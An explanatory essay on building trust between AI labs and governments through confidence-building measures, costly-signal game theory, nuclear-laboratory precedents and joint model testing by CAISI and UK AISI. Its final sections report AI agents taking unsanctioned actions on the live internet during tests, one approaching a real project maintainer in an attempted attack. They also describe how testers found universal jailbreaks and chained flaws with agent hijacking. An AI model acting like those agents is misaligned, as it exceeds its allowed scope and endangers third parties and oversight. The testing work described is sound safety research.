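# Building trust between AI labs and governments through transparency and joint security activities

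## Where the idea comes from and whom it concerns

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to do security work with governments. The two sides test models before release, share information about attacks and failures, and rehearse for crises. One purpose is to find dangers early. Another is for each side to learn whether the other keeps its word, which matters when neither can easily check.

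A government learns what goes on inside a lab from the lab's own account and from whatever tests the lab permits. A lab that gives a model to a defence ministry may then be unable to monitor it. Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, told a US appeals court in April 2026 that once the US defence department has deployed its models, it cannot see them and has no "kill switch" to turn them off, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Rival governments know even less, since they cannot inspect the other country's labs or its armed forces. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years, calls language models, defence agencies and war zones all "black boxes" in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*.

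### Confidence-building measures before AI

The idea comes from diplomacy, where a confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a party's conduct more predictable and so lowers the chance of conflict through misunderstanding. Global Partners Digital (2019) explains that during the Cold War, an ordinary military exercise or troop movement near a border could look like the start of an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed on a hotline in 1963 (in practice a telegraph circuit and a radio circuit) and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they added an agreement on naval activities in international waters. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas traces the term's diplomatic use to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states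 agreed to voluntary notice and observation of major military activities. A document signed in Stockholm in 1986, 23 years after the hotline agreement, made some of the measures verifiable, and the Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of military information. Puscas concedes that the measures have not always worked.

### The 2023 workshop

In 2023 OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on how to apply this tool to AI. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already proposed measures for military AI in 2021, and UNIDIR (2023) was starting its own project. The workshop focused on foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, and included people from the firms that build these models.

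The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), list 23 authors. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, Berkeley and several think tanks, including the Center for a New American Security. The authors write that people from government also attended, but no named author worked for a government or a Chinese organisation. Some participants stayed anonymous, but as far as the names show, this document about what rivals might agree to was written by only one side. The authors add that its claims do not represent their employers' views.

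The authors sorted their proposals under four headings and warned that many measures fit more than one.

| Category | What the proceedings offer under it |
|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | Crisis hotlines; sharing reports of incidents |
| Transparency | System cards, in which a developer sets out a model's intended uses, limits and test results; watermarks and other marks of origin for AI-made content; published procedures for testing and approving AI systems |
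| Observation and verification | Examples from arms treaties and a discussion of chip export controls, with no new measure for AI |
| Cooperation and integration | Joint red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's dangerous abilities or make it fail; tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions as an invented crisis unfolds; sharing of datasets and evaluations |

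The workshop paper takes these headings from a United Nations list, UNODA's *Military Confidence-Building Measures*, which has five categories. It adds transparency and drops two: training, and "military constraints" such as limits on exercises, weapons or troop numbers. The paper doesn't explain the omission, but a likely reason is its observation elsewhere that states seldom limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that adversaries will do the same. Puscas likewise finds that in multilateral talks states have promoted constraints less often than transparency or cooperation. Nothing on the workshop's list requires a lab or an army to stop building anything.

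*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* opens its chapter on cooperation with a short claim about trust. It says that parties can coordinate security activities to build trust and learn from one another. Where trust is higher, such activities can encourage openness about military capabilities, but "in low trust environments, even simulation exercises can be difficult to organize." Shoker and colleagues give no case or citation for this passage. The recent failure they do examine, the Chinese military's refusal of an American hotline call in February 2023, did not involve a joint exercise. Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) explain in their summary of the proceedings that workshop participants drew on personal experience, historical examples and extrapolation from other fields. The claim is therefore a plausible, informed hypothesis that nobody at the workshop had tested.

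### Why the authors thought the tool suited AI

A treaty has to name what it limits, which is awkward for AI. AI has been described as an "enabling technology", and the UN convention on certain conventional weapons covers items its members have identified as weapons. A model that writes text therefore falls outside the convention, even if it could influence the course of a war. Developers also discover some of a model's abilities only after training, through red teaming and other tests. A voluntary measure can become more specific as they learn more. It also needs fewer parties, and a government risks less of its reputation by joining because it can revise the measure or withdraw if it dislikes the result. For the same reasons, the parties can start small and build towards formal rules.

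A measure is less reassuring if states can abandon it without consequence. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless counts revocability as an advantage, because a state can withdraw from a measure to protest against a competitor's behaviour. As an example of the opposite conduct, it notes that Russia kept sending the United States information about missile launches under a Cold War arrangement after the invasion of Ukraine. A state that keeps up a practice when relations are bad gives some evidence about itself, and that evidence is stronger if the state could easily have stopped.

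The paper's other argument, which is more specific to AI, is that research to make models more capable is separate from research to make them safer. For example, a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, and its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure. Labs can therefore share methods for testing models and getting them to refuse dangerous requests without revealing how they make models more capable, and they already publish some safety research for this reason.

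This seems right about methods but too optimistic about results. Testers who report that a model can plan a cyberattack reveal something about its power, even if they leave out details of its design. Shoker and colleagues are more careful in their 2024 article, writing that red teaming can show what a model does with less risk of revealing how its developer built it. That may be enough protection between two labs, but a defence ministry may well want to keep the capability itself secret.

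The workshop participants also saw obstacles. Technologists and policymakers know different things, and a diplomat who does not know what her own country's labs can do will struggle to give another country assurances about their capabilities. Participants wanted more frank meetings between the two groups, but these had been sporadic and dependent on volunteers. The United States and Britain have since gained some ability to learn what labs can do through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which both test models with the labs.

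It was also unclear who should run the measures. A scheme for sharing information about incidents needs money, a reliable third party and enough staff to check the reports. Participants suggested new offices inside existing agencies, or an international institution. Two breakout groups independently suggested an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the authors call this analogy potentially problematic.

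They also worried about incentives. One idea was to reward states for accepting monitoring by giving them access to testing facilities and shared data. But the United States and China already have plenty of data, so the reward would appeal least to the two countries whose participation matters most. Weaker states might suspect that the measures would leave them further behind.

### Trust, confidence and verification

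It helps to distinguish trust from confidence, though people often use the words interchangeably and the UN's standard definition of a confidence-building measure includes building "mutual trust". Trust is a belief, strong enough to act on at some risk, that another party will keep its word and not exploit what it receives. Confidence is an expectation about how another party will behave, and it may rest on habit, law or self-interest. Verification means checking a claim without relying on the word of the party making it.

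Suppose a lab tells its government that it has fixed a fault that let users obtain instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Officials can verify this, at least for the original attack, by running that attack against the repaired model and seeing it fail. If the lab reported each of its last ten known faults within a week, officials can also have confidence that it will report the next one promptly. That confidence does not require a good opinion of the lab, which may be prompt only because the law fines late reports. The record is still not proof, because officials do not know about faults the lab never reported. Officials trust the lab when they give it a classified list of viruses to test against, even though a leak would do real harm and none of their checks has shown what the lab will do with the list.

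Reddie and colleagues write that states often introduce confidence-building measures in "trustless" environments, to make an adversary's motives more predictable. This helps explain why the workshop recommends the measures for low-trust settings, where each side expects the other to turn shared information against it, even though it warns that exercises are hard to organise there. Measures differ in how much trust they need at the start. Two governments that install a hotline reveal almost nothing, but officials in a crisis exercise may show how they would decide under pressure, and a rival could use that. An exercise that is unthinkable in a low-trust setting can therefore be routine when the parties expect each other to protect what they share.

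### Three relationships

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 suggests that a lab and its own government can distrust each other even though they share a legal system and usually an enemy. Scientific American reported that Claude had, by public accounts, become the first large language model inside classified systems in late 2024. The Pentagon then demanded use for "all lawful purposes", while one official conceded that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly, as Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A government in that position fears depending on a supplier it cannot command. The Hacker News quoted the Pentagon in *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) as saying that it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain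 risk. The Pentagon also has reason to worry that a lab will change its rules. OpenAI prohibited all military use when Shoker joined in 2021 and dropped the prohibition in 2024.

The lab fears that the government will use a model for something the lab has ruled out and that the lab will never hear of it. Anthropic said it wanted to keep serving the department with two safeguards in place. It later told the court that it cannot see or switch off deployed models. That should reassure a general who worries about interference, but it is also an admission that the company could not detect a breach of its own terms. OpenAI (2026), in a letter about its own Pentagon agreement, describes a different arrangement in which embedded staff will provide oversight and the company will work with the department to correct any use that breaks the terms. Outsiders have only the company's word for how well this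 would work. The Pentagon's own information about use was also incomplete. Defense One (2026) reported that the department was asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools.

Shoker and colleagues say less about a lab and a foreign government, but the fears on each side can be inferred. The government may come to rely on a model whose maker answers to another state, which could order the lab to withhold the model or to pass on what it learns about its foreign customers. The lab has to worry that test results or technical details will reach a competitor or an intelligence service. It also has to worry about the law at home. American arms-export rules restrict what a company may tell foreigners about some technologies with both civil and military uses, so many labs red team only with information that the rules do not control. The seriousness of these risks depends on the countries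 involved. An American lab takes a much smaller risk by showing a model to British testers than by showing it to Chinese officials.

Rival governments distrust each other and have poor evidence about each other's AI. Each fears that the other is hiding a capability, and that anything it reveals about its own will help the other to copy or defeat it. Shoker and colleagues point out that knowing a state has AI reveals little about its intentions, since the same general model can summarise documents or help to select targets. States have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate what their models can do, and the 2023 proceedings acknowledge that outsiders can struggle to check a system card even where nobody is hostile. Fear of the other side also discourages restraint. France's Defence Ethics Committee advised continued research into autonomy in weapons partly because an enemy might use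 such weapons against French troops or civilians.

The labs complicate this relationship because a government can assure a rival only about what it knows, and private companies hold much of the information that matters. The rival has even less information. When the Pentagon cleared eight firms for its classified networks in May 2026, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai relied on an account in Breaking Defense, an American trade publication. The official aim was to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier, but the analysts concluded that the change would also weaken any single company's power to enforce its own usage rules. They may be right, but they inferred this from a press announcement about another country's contracts.

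## How working together can create trust

A government that must guess a rival's intentions from press announcements may refuse to cooperate even when both would gain. Game theorists call this the assurance problem, and it can also arise between partners.

Suppose an AI lab has found a way around its own model's safeguards, and an intelligence agency knows which hackers are looking for such a weakness. If each tells the other, the lab can fix the weakness in time. If only the lab shares, the agency might leak the details or exploit the weakness itself, and the lab would have done better to stay silent. The agency similarly risks exposing its sources. Both may therefore stay silent, even though each would prefer to share if the other did too.

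In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, both players most prefer mutual cooperation, and only doubt about each other prevents it. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so reassurance is useless. In practice, a player cannot see which game it is in, because that depends on what its partner wants.

### Costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance around this uncertainty. He treats trust as a player's estimate of the probability that its partner would rather return cooperation than exploit it. The central result of his *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that two trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. They do so by sending costly signals, which are acts that show good intentions because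 a party with bad intentions would find them too risky. Kydd used the model to discuss how Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out Kydd's reasoning for why an untrustworthy party loses more by cooperating than a trustworthy one does. Both lose equally if they cooperate and the partner exploits them. But the untrustworthy party also gives up a chance to exploit the partner, which the trustworthy party never wanted.

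In Kydd's model, the parties meet twice. The first meeting has adjustable stakes, and each side sees what the other did before they meet again over something that matters more. If the first stakes are very low, an untrustworthy party cooperates so that it can exploit the other side in the second meeting. If they are very high, even a trustworthy party won't cooperate. At some level in between, only trustworthy parties cooperate, so each side learns whether the other is trustworthy.

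Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of each other, doubt that this middle range occurs in practice. They argue that a signal is either too dangerous for an honest state to send or so safe that a hostile state will send it too. Kydd answers that a suitable range always exists, however little the parties trust each other at the start, as long as they begin with smaller stakes.

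### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab is deciding whether to share what it knows with a government agency. The lab gets 3 if both cooperate, -2 if it shares and the agency exploits this, 2 if it holds back while the agency shares, and 0 if neither shares.

Suppose the lab thinks there is a probability p that the agency is trustworthy and will share. Sharing is then worth 3p - 2(1 - p), or 5p - 2, and holding back is worth 2p. The two are equal when p is 2/3, so the lab should share only if p is at least 2/3.

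Suppose the lab starts out thinking there is a 0.4 probability that the agency is trustworthy, and the agency then publishes a promise to protect whatever companies tell it. Suppose also that trustworthy agencies do this 95% of the time and untrustworthy ones 50% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, raises the lab's belief to (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.56, which is still too low. If the agency instead does something that untrustworthy agencies do only 10% of the time, such as handing over its own secret intelligence before asking for anything, the belief rises to about 0.86.

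| Belief at the start | What the agency does | Belief afterwards | Should the lab share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | One cheap act (95% against 50%) | 0.56 | No |
| 0.4 | One costly act (95% against 10%) | 0.86 | Yes |
| 0.1 | One costly act | 0.51 | No |
| 0.1 | Two independent costly acts | 0.91 | Yes |

A lab that starts at 0.1 needs to see the agency take a second action that requires a real sacrifice and is independent of the first. Five easy actions, such as publishing promises, would also move the lab past the threshold if they were independent of each other. But an agency willing to publish one insincere promise will probably publish five, so the later ones add almost nothing.

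Trust also falls faster than it rises. If the lab's belief that the agency is trustworthy has reached 0.91 and the agency then refuses to make a third sacrifice, which trustworthy agencies refuse only 5% of the time, that belief drops to about 0.36.

The size of the steps matters as well as their number. Suppose now that each side gives the other only a 0.1 chance of being trustworthy, and that they will play the game once at a fraction s of the full stakes and then again at full stakes. An untrustworthy party has the same payoffs except that it prefers exploitation (3) to mutual cooperation (2). If cooperation in the first round is to prove good faith, two conditions must hold:

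- A trustworthy party must be willing to take the risk. Cooperating is worth 0.1 × (3s + 3) - 0.9 × 2s over the two rounds, and holding back is worth 0.1 × 2s, so it cooperates only if s is below about 0.18.
- An untrustworthy party must find it too expensive to pretend. The same sum with its own payoffs shows that it stops pretending only if s is above about 0.16.

So the parties should begin with something worth about a sixth of what they eventually hope to share. If their trust starts at 0.4 instead, the first step can be worth anything from 75% to 150% of the second. Lower trust therefore requires smaller steps and makes the right size much harder to choose. No real lab or ministry can measure its stakes to within two percentage points, so a single well-chosen step will seldom show whether the other side can be trusted. A series of modest steps, each a little larger than the last, gives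 the parties more chances and limits what they lose if they have misjudged. This fits the advice of Shoker and colleagues to "start small", but a step must still be large enough to tempt a cheat if it is to expose one.

### Intentions, competence and personal ties

Kydd's model deals only with intentions. A partner can mean well and still lose a secret, for example by keeping a lab's unreleased model on a badly protected computer. The other side can often see directly whether a partner is competent and follows its own procedures when nobody is pressing it to. When a government tests a model before its release, the lab sees how the testers store it, who has access to it, and whether the findings reach anyone who shouldn't have them.

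Repeated contact can also create personal ties. An engineer who has worked for weeks with her counterpart in another organisation knows whom to call when something goes wrong, and has some idea whether he exaggerates. Such ties can make an institution easier to deal with, but they are between individuals, who change jobs and rarely make policy.

One of these kinds of trust can exist without the others. Two teams may like each other while their governments remain hostile, or a government may be sure of an ally's loyalty but doubt its computer security. Cooperation between American and Soviet nuclear scientists, and later between American and Russian ones, shows how useful each kind of trust was.

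### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of nuclear test explosions. According to van der Vink and Paine's critical history of the negotiations, both countries began observing the treaty in 1977 without ratifying it. One obstacle to ratification was a disagreement over how to measure each other's explosions. In 1987 the two governments sent specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, and the specialists decided to settle the question by experiment.

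*30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the agreement that the two foreign ministers signed in Moscow on 30 May 1988. Each country would explode a nuclear device at its own test site, and teams from both countries would be at the site to measure the explosion with their own instruments. They could then compare their methods on the same explosions.

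Seismologists can estimate the size of an explosion from far away, but the United States also had a method called CORRTEX that worked only at close range. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, explains that technicians bury a cable in a hole about 50 feet from the one that holds the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the speed of the crushing gives the size of the explosion. To use this method on a rival's test, a country has to send its own people to the test site.

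The American explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever* describes Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, sitting nervously in a control room 30 miles away while seven leading Soviet scientists watched. He wondered what would happen to America's nuclear deterrent if the bomb fizzled. By letting the Soviet scientists watch, the Americans risked revealing a weakness. The Soviet Union held its test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, the following month.

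Each side learned how well the other's instruments worked and how its specialists ran a test. The two countries then agreed on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. But Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to *Joint Verification Experiment* by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of the Soviet weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, recalled that the process built trust step by step, and that an American colleague admitted he had imagined Soviet people quite differently.

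In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), Wade, an American official involved in the negotiations, recalls that the presence of Soviet scientists caused tension among the workers at the test site. The favorable accounts of the cooperation come mostly from people who took part and later wanted it to continue.

It is harder to say what the experiment revealed about intentions. A state that planned to cheat on the limit would presumably not want to give its rival practice in measuring its bombs, so the invitation was some evidence of good faith. *Trust or verification* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) discusses another treaty of the period, on intermediate-range missiles, and argues that accepting verification is itself an act of trust, because a state that lets inspectors in makes itself vulnerable. On that view, some trust has to exist before the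 checking starts.

Van der Vink and Paine agree that the talks of 1982 to 1990 changed attitudes about Soviet compliance, but they argue that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and presented them as a fatal flaw. If so, the technical dispute was partly a pretext for a political one. Although the experiment could remove that pretext, it could not have persuaded people who wanted to keep testing for other reasons.

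### Two decades of cooperation between nuclear laboratories

The contacts continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. Less than two months later, in February 1992, the directors of the two Russian weapons design laboratories visited Livermore and Los Alamos, and the American directors visited the formerly secret cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk, as Hecker recounts in *Nuclear cooperation essential*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Over the next two decades, thousands of scientists took part, working on weapons safety, securing nuclear materials against theft and keeping weapons experts from selling their skills abroad.

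*The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (2011) describes a division of labour that made the cooperation effective. Officials set the goals, found the money and coordinated the programme, while scientists built trust with their Russian counterparts and worked out the technical plans. Cooperation grew quickly in the 1990s, and the article attributes its later stagnation mainly to the loss of this balance between officials and scientists.

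Hecker (2023) judges the results a success. He writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true: there was no disaster, the loss of material was minimal, and nobody stole or sold a weapon. However, he helped lead the work, and there is no comparable case without cooperation, so it is unclear how much of this outcome was due to the cooperation. Much of the record is similarly limited because it comes from people who took part. The Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, a review of the two-volume history that Hecker edited, notes that the history is based on testimony from more than 100 participants.

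In September 2013 the US Energy Department and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, signed an agreement that promised scientists extensive access to each other's most sensitive laboratories. By Kydd's logic, 25 years of successful smaller steps should lead to such an agreement. But after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Energy Department barred Russian scientists from its nuclear laboratories and American scientists from travelling to Russia (The Moscow Times, 2016). Russia ended most joint work on securing nuclear materials that December. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) reported that Rosatom blamed Washington for cancelling the visits and said such work should not depend on changes in the political environment. In autumn 2016 Russia also ended the 2013 agreement and suspended another on disposing of weapons plutonium (Hecker, Bulletin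 of the Atomic Scientists, 2016).

The personal ties seem to have survived. Veterans of the 1988 experiment in Snezhinsk wrote warmly to Hecker on its thirtieth anniversary, and he replied just as warmly. The two governments had celebrated the twenty-fifth anniversary together in Nevada but said nothing on the thirtieth. Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*, another review of this history, argues that such relationships can still help to overcome obstacles that officials at headquarters cannot. That may be true once the officials allow a meeting. But the scientists who trusted each other could not keep the programme open, and the people who closed it were reacting to a territorial war unrelated to the laboratories. AI lab staff and government testers who trust each other could likewise be unable to continue their work if a minister and a chief executive fall out.

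### Studies of joint military exercises

The nuclear laboratories are a single case, but there are thousands of joint military exercises to study. *The causes and consequences of joint military exercises*, a Stanford dissertation, collects data on more than 5,000 of them and finds that their use has grown since 1980, including among countries with no formal defence alliance. The dissertation attributes this partly to the end of the Cold War, after which defence bureaucracies looked for new missions that suited joint exercises, and partly to the growing use of armed forces for tasks such as peacekeeping.

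Most statistical studies of joint military exercises test whether they make conflict more likely. In *Deterrence and Restraint*, Kuo and Blankenship (2021) applied a two-stage statistical model to exercises from 1973 to 2003. They analysed directed dyads, which means that France's conduct towards Italy and Italy's towards France counted separately. Exercises in general did not escalate conflict, and exercises with allies made escalation less likely. They argue that an exercise deters adversaries, while the alliance restrains a partner that might otherwise be emboldened to start a conflict.

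Findings conflict on how North Korea responds to the joint exercises that American and South Korean forces have held on the Korean peninsula since 1976. D'Orazio (2012), in *War Games*, matched new data on the exercises with a database of political events that software had coded from news reports, and found that North Korea did not systematically escalate its words or actions around the time of an exercise. Bernhardt and Sukin (2021), in *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, conclude that the exercises provoke North Korea and fail to deter it.

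The Korean studies track how North Korea reacts to exercises, and Kuo and Blankenship track whether conflict escalates. None of these studies measures trust between the partners. American and South Korean officers could finish an exercise trusting each other completely or not at all, and North Korea's behaviour would not show which. The studies are useful for the narrower point that rivals also watch exercises, and what reassures a partner may alarm them.

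### Which comes first, trust or cooperation?

Trust and cooperation may be linked because parties that already trust each other are the most likely to cooperate, not because cooperation creates trust. Allies, for example, hold joint exercises because they are already allies. The James Martin Center itself describes the Joint Verification Experiment as a product of the thaw in relations that followed Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The end of the laboratory programme also fits this explanation, since relations worsened before the cooperation declined.

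This seriously weakens the nuclear case as proof that joint work creates trust, but it does not show that the work had no effect. The thaw explains why Soviet scientists came to Nevada, but not why Avrorin's American colleague changed his mind about them after he arrived. The growth of exercises between countries without an alliance also suggests that armed forces sometimes work together for their own reasons. Even so, a bureaucracy looking for a mission will probably turn first to a partner it likes.

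Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer paired the players at random, so earlier friendship cannot explain the results. It also gave each player the payoffs of either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy player. Each player knew only the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Each pair then played two rounds, and the stakes in the first ranged from a fifth to double those in the second. After the first round, each player guessed the other's type for a small reward.

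Signals worked roughly as Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. Players also raised their trust more after seeing a partner cooperate at high stakes than at low stakes. Pairs of trustworthy players later cooperated most often when the first-round stakes had been in the middle range.

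However, the effects were much weaker than the theory predicts. With high starting trust and the best stakes, only 54% of trustworthy pairs cooperated in the second round. With low starting trust, 60% to 80% of them failed to cooperate, even at middling stakes. In one high-trust condition, cooperating first would have earned a trustworthy player an average of $0.91, against $0.65 for holding back, yet many players in such favourable conditions still held back. They guessed correctly about their partners 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes suggest that some people assume the worst by temperament. The results fit poorly with Kydd's claim that two well-meaning parties can always reassure each other, however suspicious they are at first, and fit better with the workshop's warning about low-trust settings.

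Yoder and Haynes accept that experienced policymakers might act more rationally than students who play for a dollar. But politicians answer to voters, who may be no easier to reassure. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans took another state's aggressive acts as proof of deep hostility but doubted its reassuring ones.

The Purdue experiment also leaves out most of what a joint security activity involves. Its players could not show that they were careful with secrets or get to know each other. To test whether those things build trust, researchers would need organisations that started working together at times unrelated to how well they got on, set for example by a lottery or a staffing rota. A government agency that tests AI models could arrange this. It could ask staff on both sides what they expect of each other before and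 after a lab's first joint test, and ask the same questions at labs still waiting their turn.

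## Testing AI models together

CAISI and UK AISI would be well placed to run such a survey, since both already routinely test models with the labs. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In each test, the lab shares something it would normally keep private, and the testers have a chance to show that they can be trusted with it.

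### The agreement

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set out how the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after release. The institute and each company would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

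The Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on its first day in office, as the legal news site Mondaq notes, but it kept the testing agreements. CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST now says the agreements are meant to lead labs to improve their products voluntarily and to give the government a clear picture of what AI can do and of the state of international competition.

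A lab that signs up to find faults in its own models also helps officials judge how American AI compares with foreign AI. The lab cannot know what a later administration will do with that information. At this stage, though, the lab reveals only that a new model is coming and roughly when, and the government reveals only which dangers it worries about. The main weakness of a voluntary agreement is that a lab can sign it and still withhold the model that worries it most.

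### What the lab hands over

Publicly available models refuse many dangerous requests. If testers ask a model to plan a cyberattack and it refuses, they learn that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have planned the attack. If it could, someone who stole the model or bypassed the safeguard could use that ability. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

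Testing the safeguards themselves takes more access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its defences against biological misuse, its internal policies on such misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The company also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, including records of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for harmful content.

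The lab takes a risk when it tells testers how its defences work and where they have failed. This information would help an attacker, and a leak could do more damage than any single flaw. Giving testers this access is therefore a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because a lab hiding a known danger would have more to fear from testers who could read its internal documents. The lab also learns from the attacks they try how skilled the testers are, and perhaps what their intelligence services expect from hostile states.

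Deep access also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have this access, so they would find some of the failures UK AISI found much harder to reproduce. That is a fair point, but a lab could use it to play down almost any result.

### A secure place to test

CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments. This is useful for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where officials may need secret information to tell whether a model's answer is right. They can check the answer without revealing that information to the lab, but the lab may not learn which questions its model answered.

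The lab may also not know who in government sees its model. CAISI convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, whose experts from several agencies give regular feedback on the tests, and evaluators from across the government can take part. A company that gives a model to the Commerce Department may therefore also be showing it to other departments, which would matter to a lab in dispute with one of them, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon.

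Testers also have to keep the model contained, which UK AISI failed to do in July 2026. According to its technical paper on the incident, quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, AISI found 19 cases in which AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet over four days and 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of a real open-source project as part of an attempted attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm.

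According to CyberScoop, OpenAI acknowledged that the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a private testing firm, had reported its models for going beyond the boundaries of tests, and it promised to review its procedures for outside testing. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A lab deciding whether to send AISI its next model now knows that AISI's containment failed, but also that AISI admits its failures in some detail, which matters in a partner that handles unreleased models.

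### Running the tests

The result of a test can depend on how long the testers persist. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. The team first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws, but then found a way to combine them with a trick that hijacks the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

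Even a persistent team can miss dangerous behavior, and a limited number of test runs can't rule out rare faults. If a model does something dangerous in 3% of runs, the probability that testers see nothing in 100 independent runs is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. So 100 clean runs rule out a rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out a rate of 1%. At that rate, the fault would occur about 10,000 times in a million uses.

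Relying on joint tests assumes that they resemble real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to get results that apply much beyond the test's settings. In the same NPR report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), both AI companies and outside evaluators describe the science of evaluation as far from sufficient.

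Tests can also overstate a danger. UK AISI and the American security firm SpecterOps built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

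But AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI published these caveats with the result. The National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

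### Report, repair and retest

Testers who find a weakness have to report it to the lab privately. CAISI reported its attack on ChatGPT Agent immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI's work with UK AISI was slower. From May to August 2025, the two teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement or the training of its classifiers, then AISI attacked the new version and the process repeated.

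Anthropic had a similar experience and was in daily contact with the government testers at critical times. The testers found several ways to get harmful material past its classifiers. One was a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic says it blocked that method and also rebuilt part of its defences so that related ones would fail.

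The repairs seem to have made attacks harder, at least for a while. OpenAI reports that AISI thought the company's safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end an attacker would probably have set off enough warnings to get banned. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models and several hours in later ones, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, which covers AISI's December 2025 report. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

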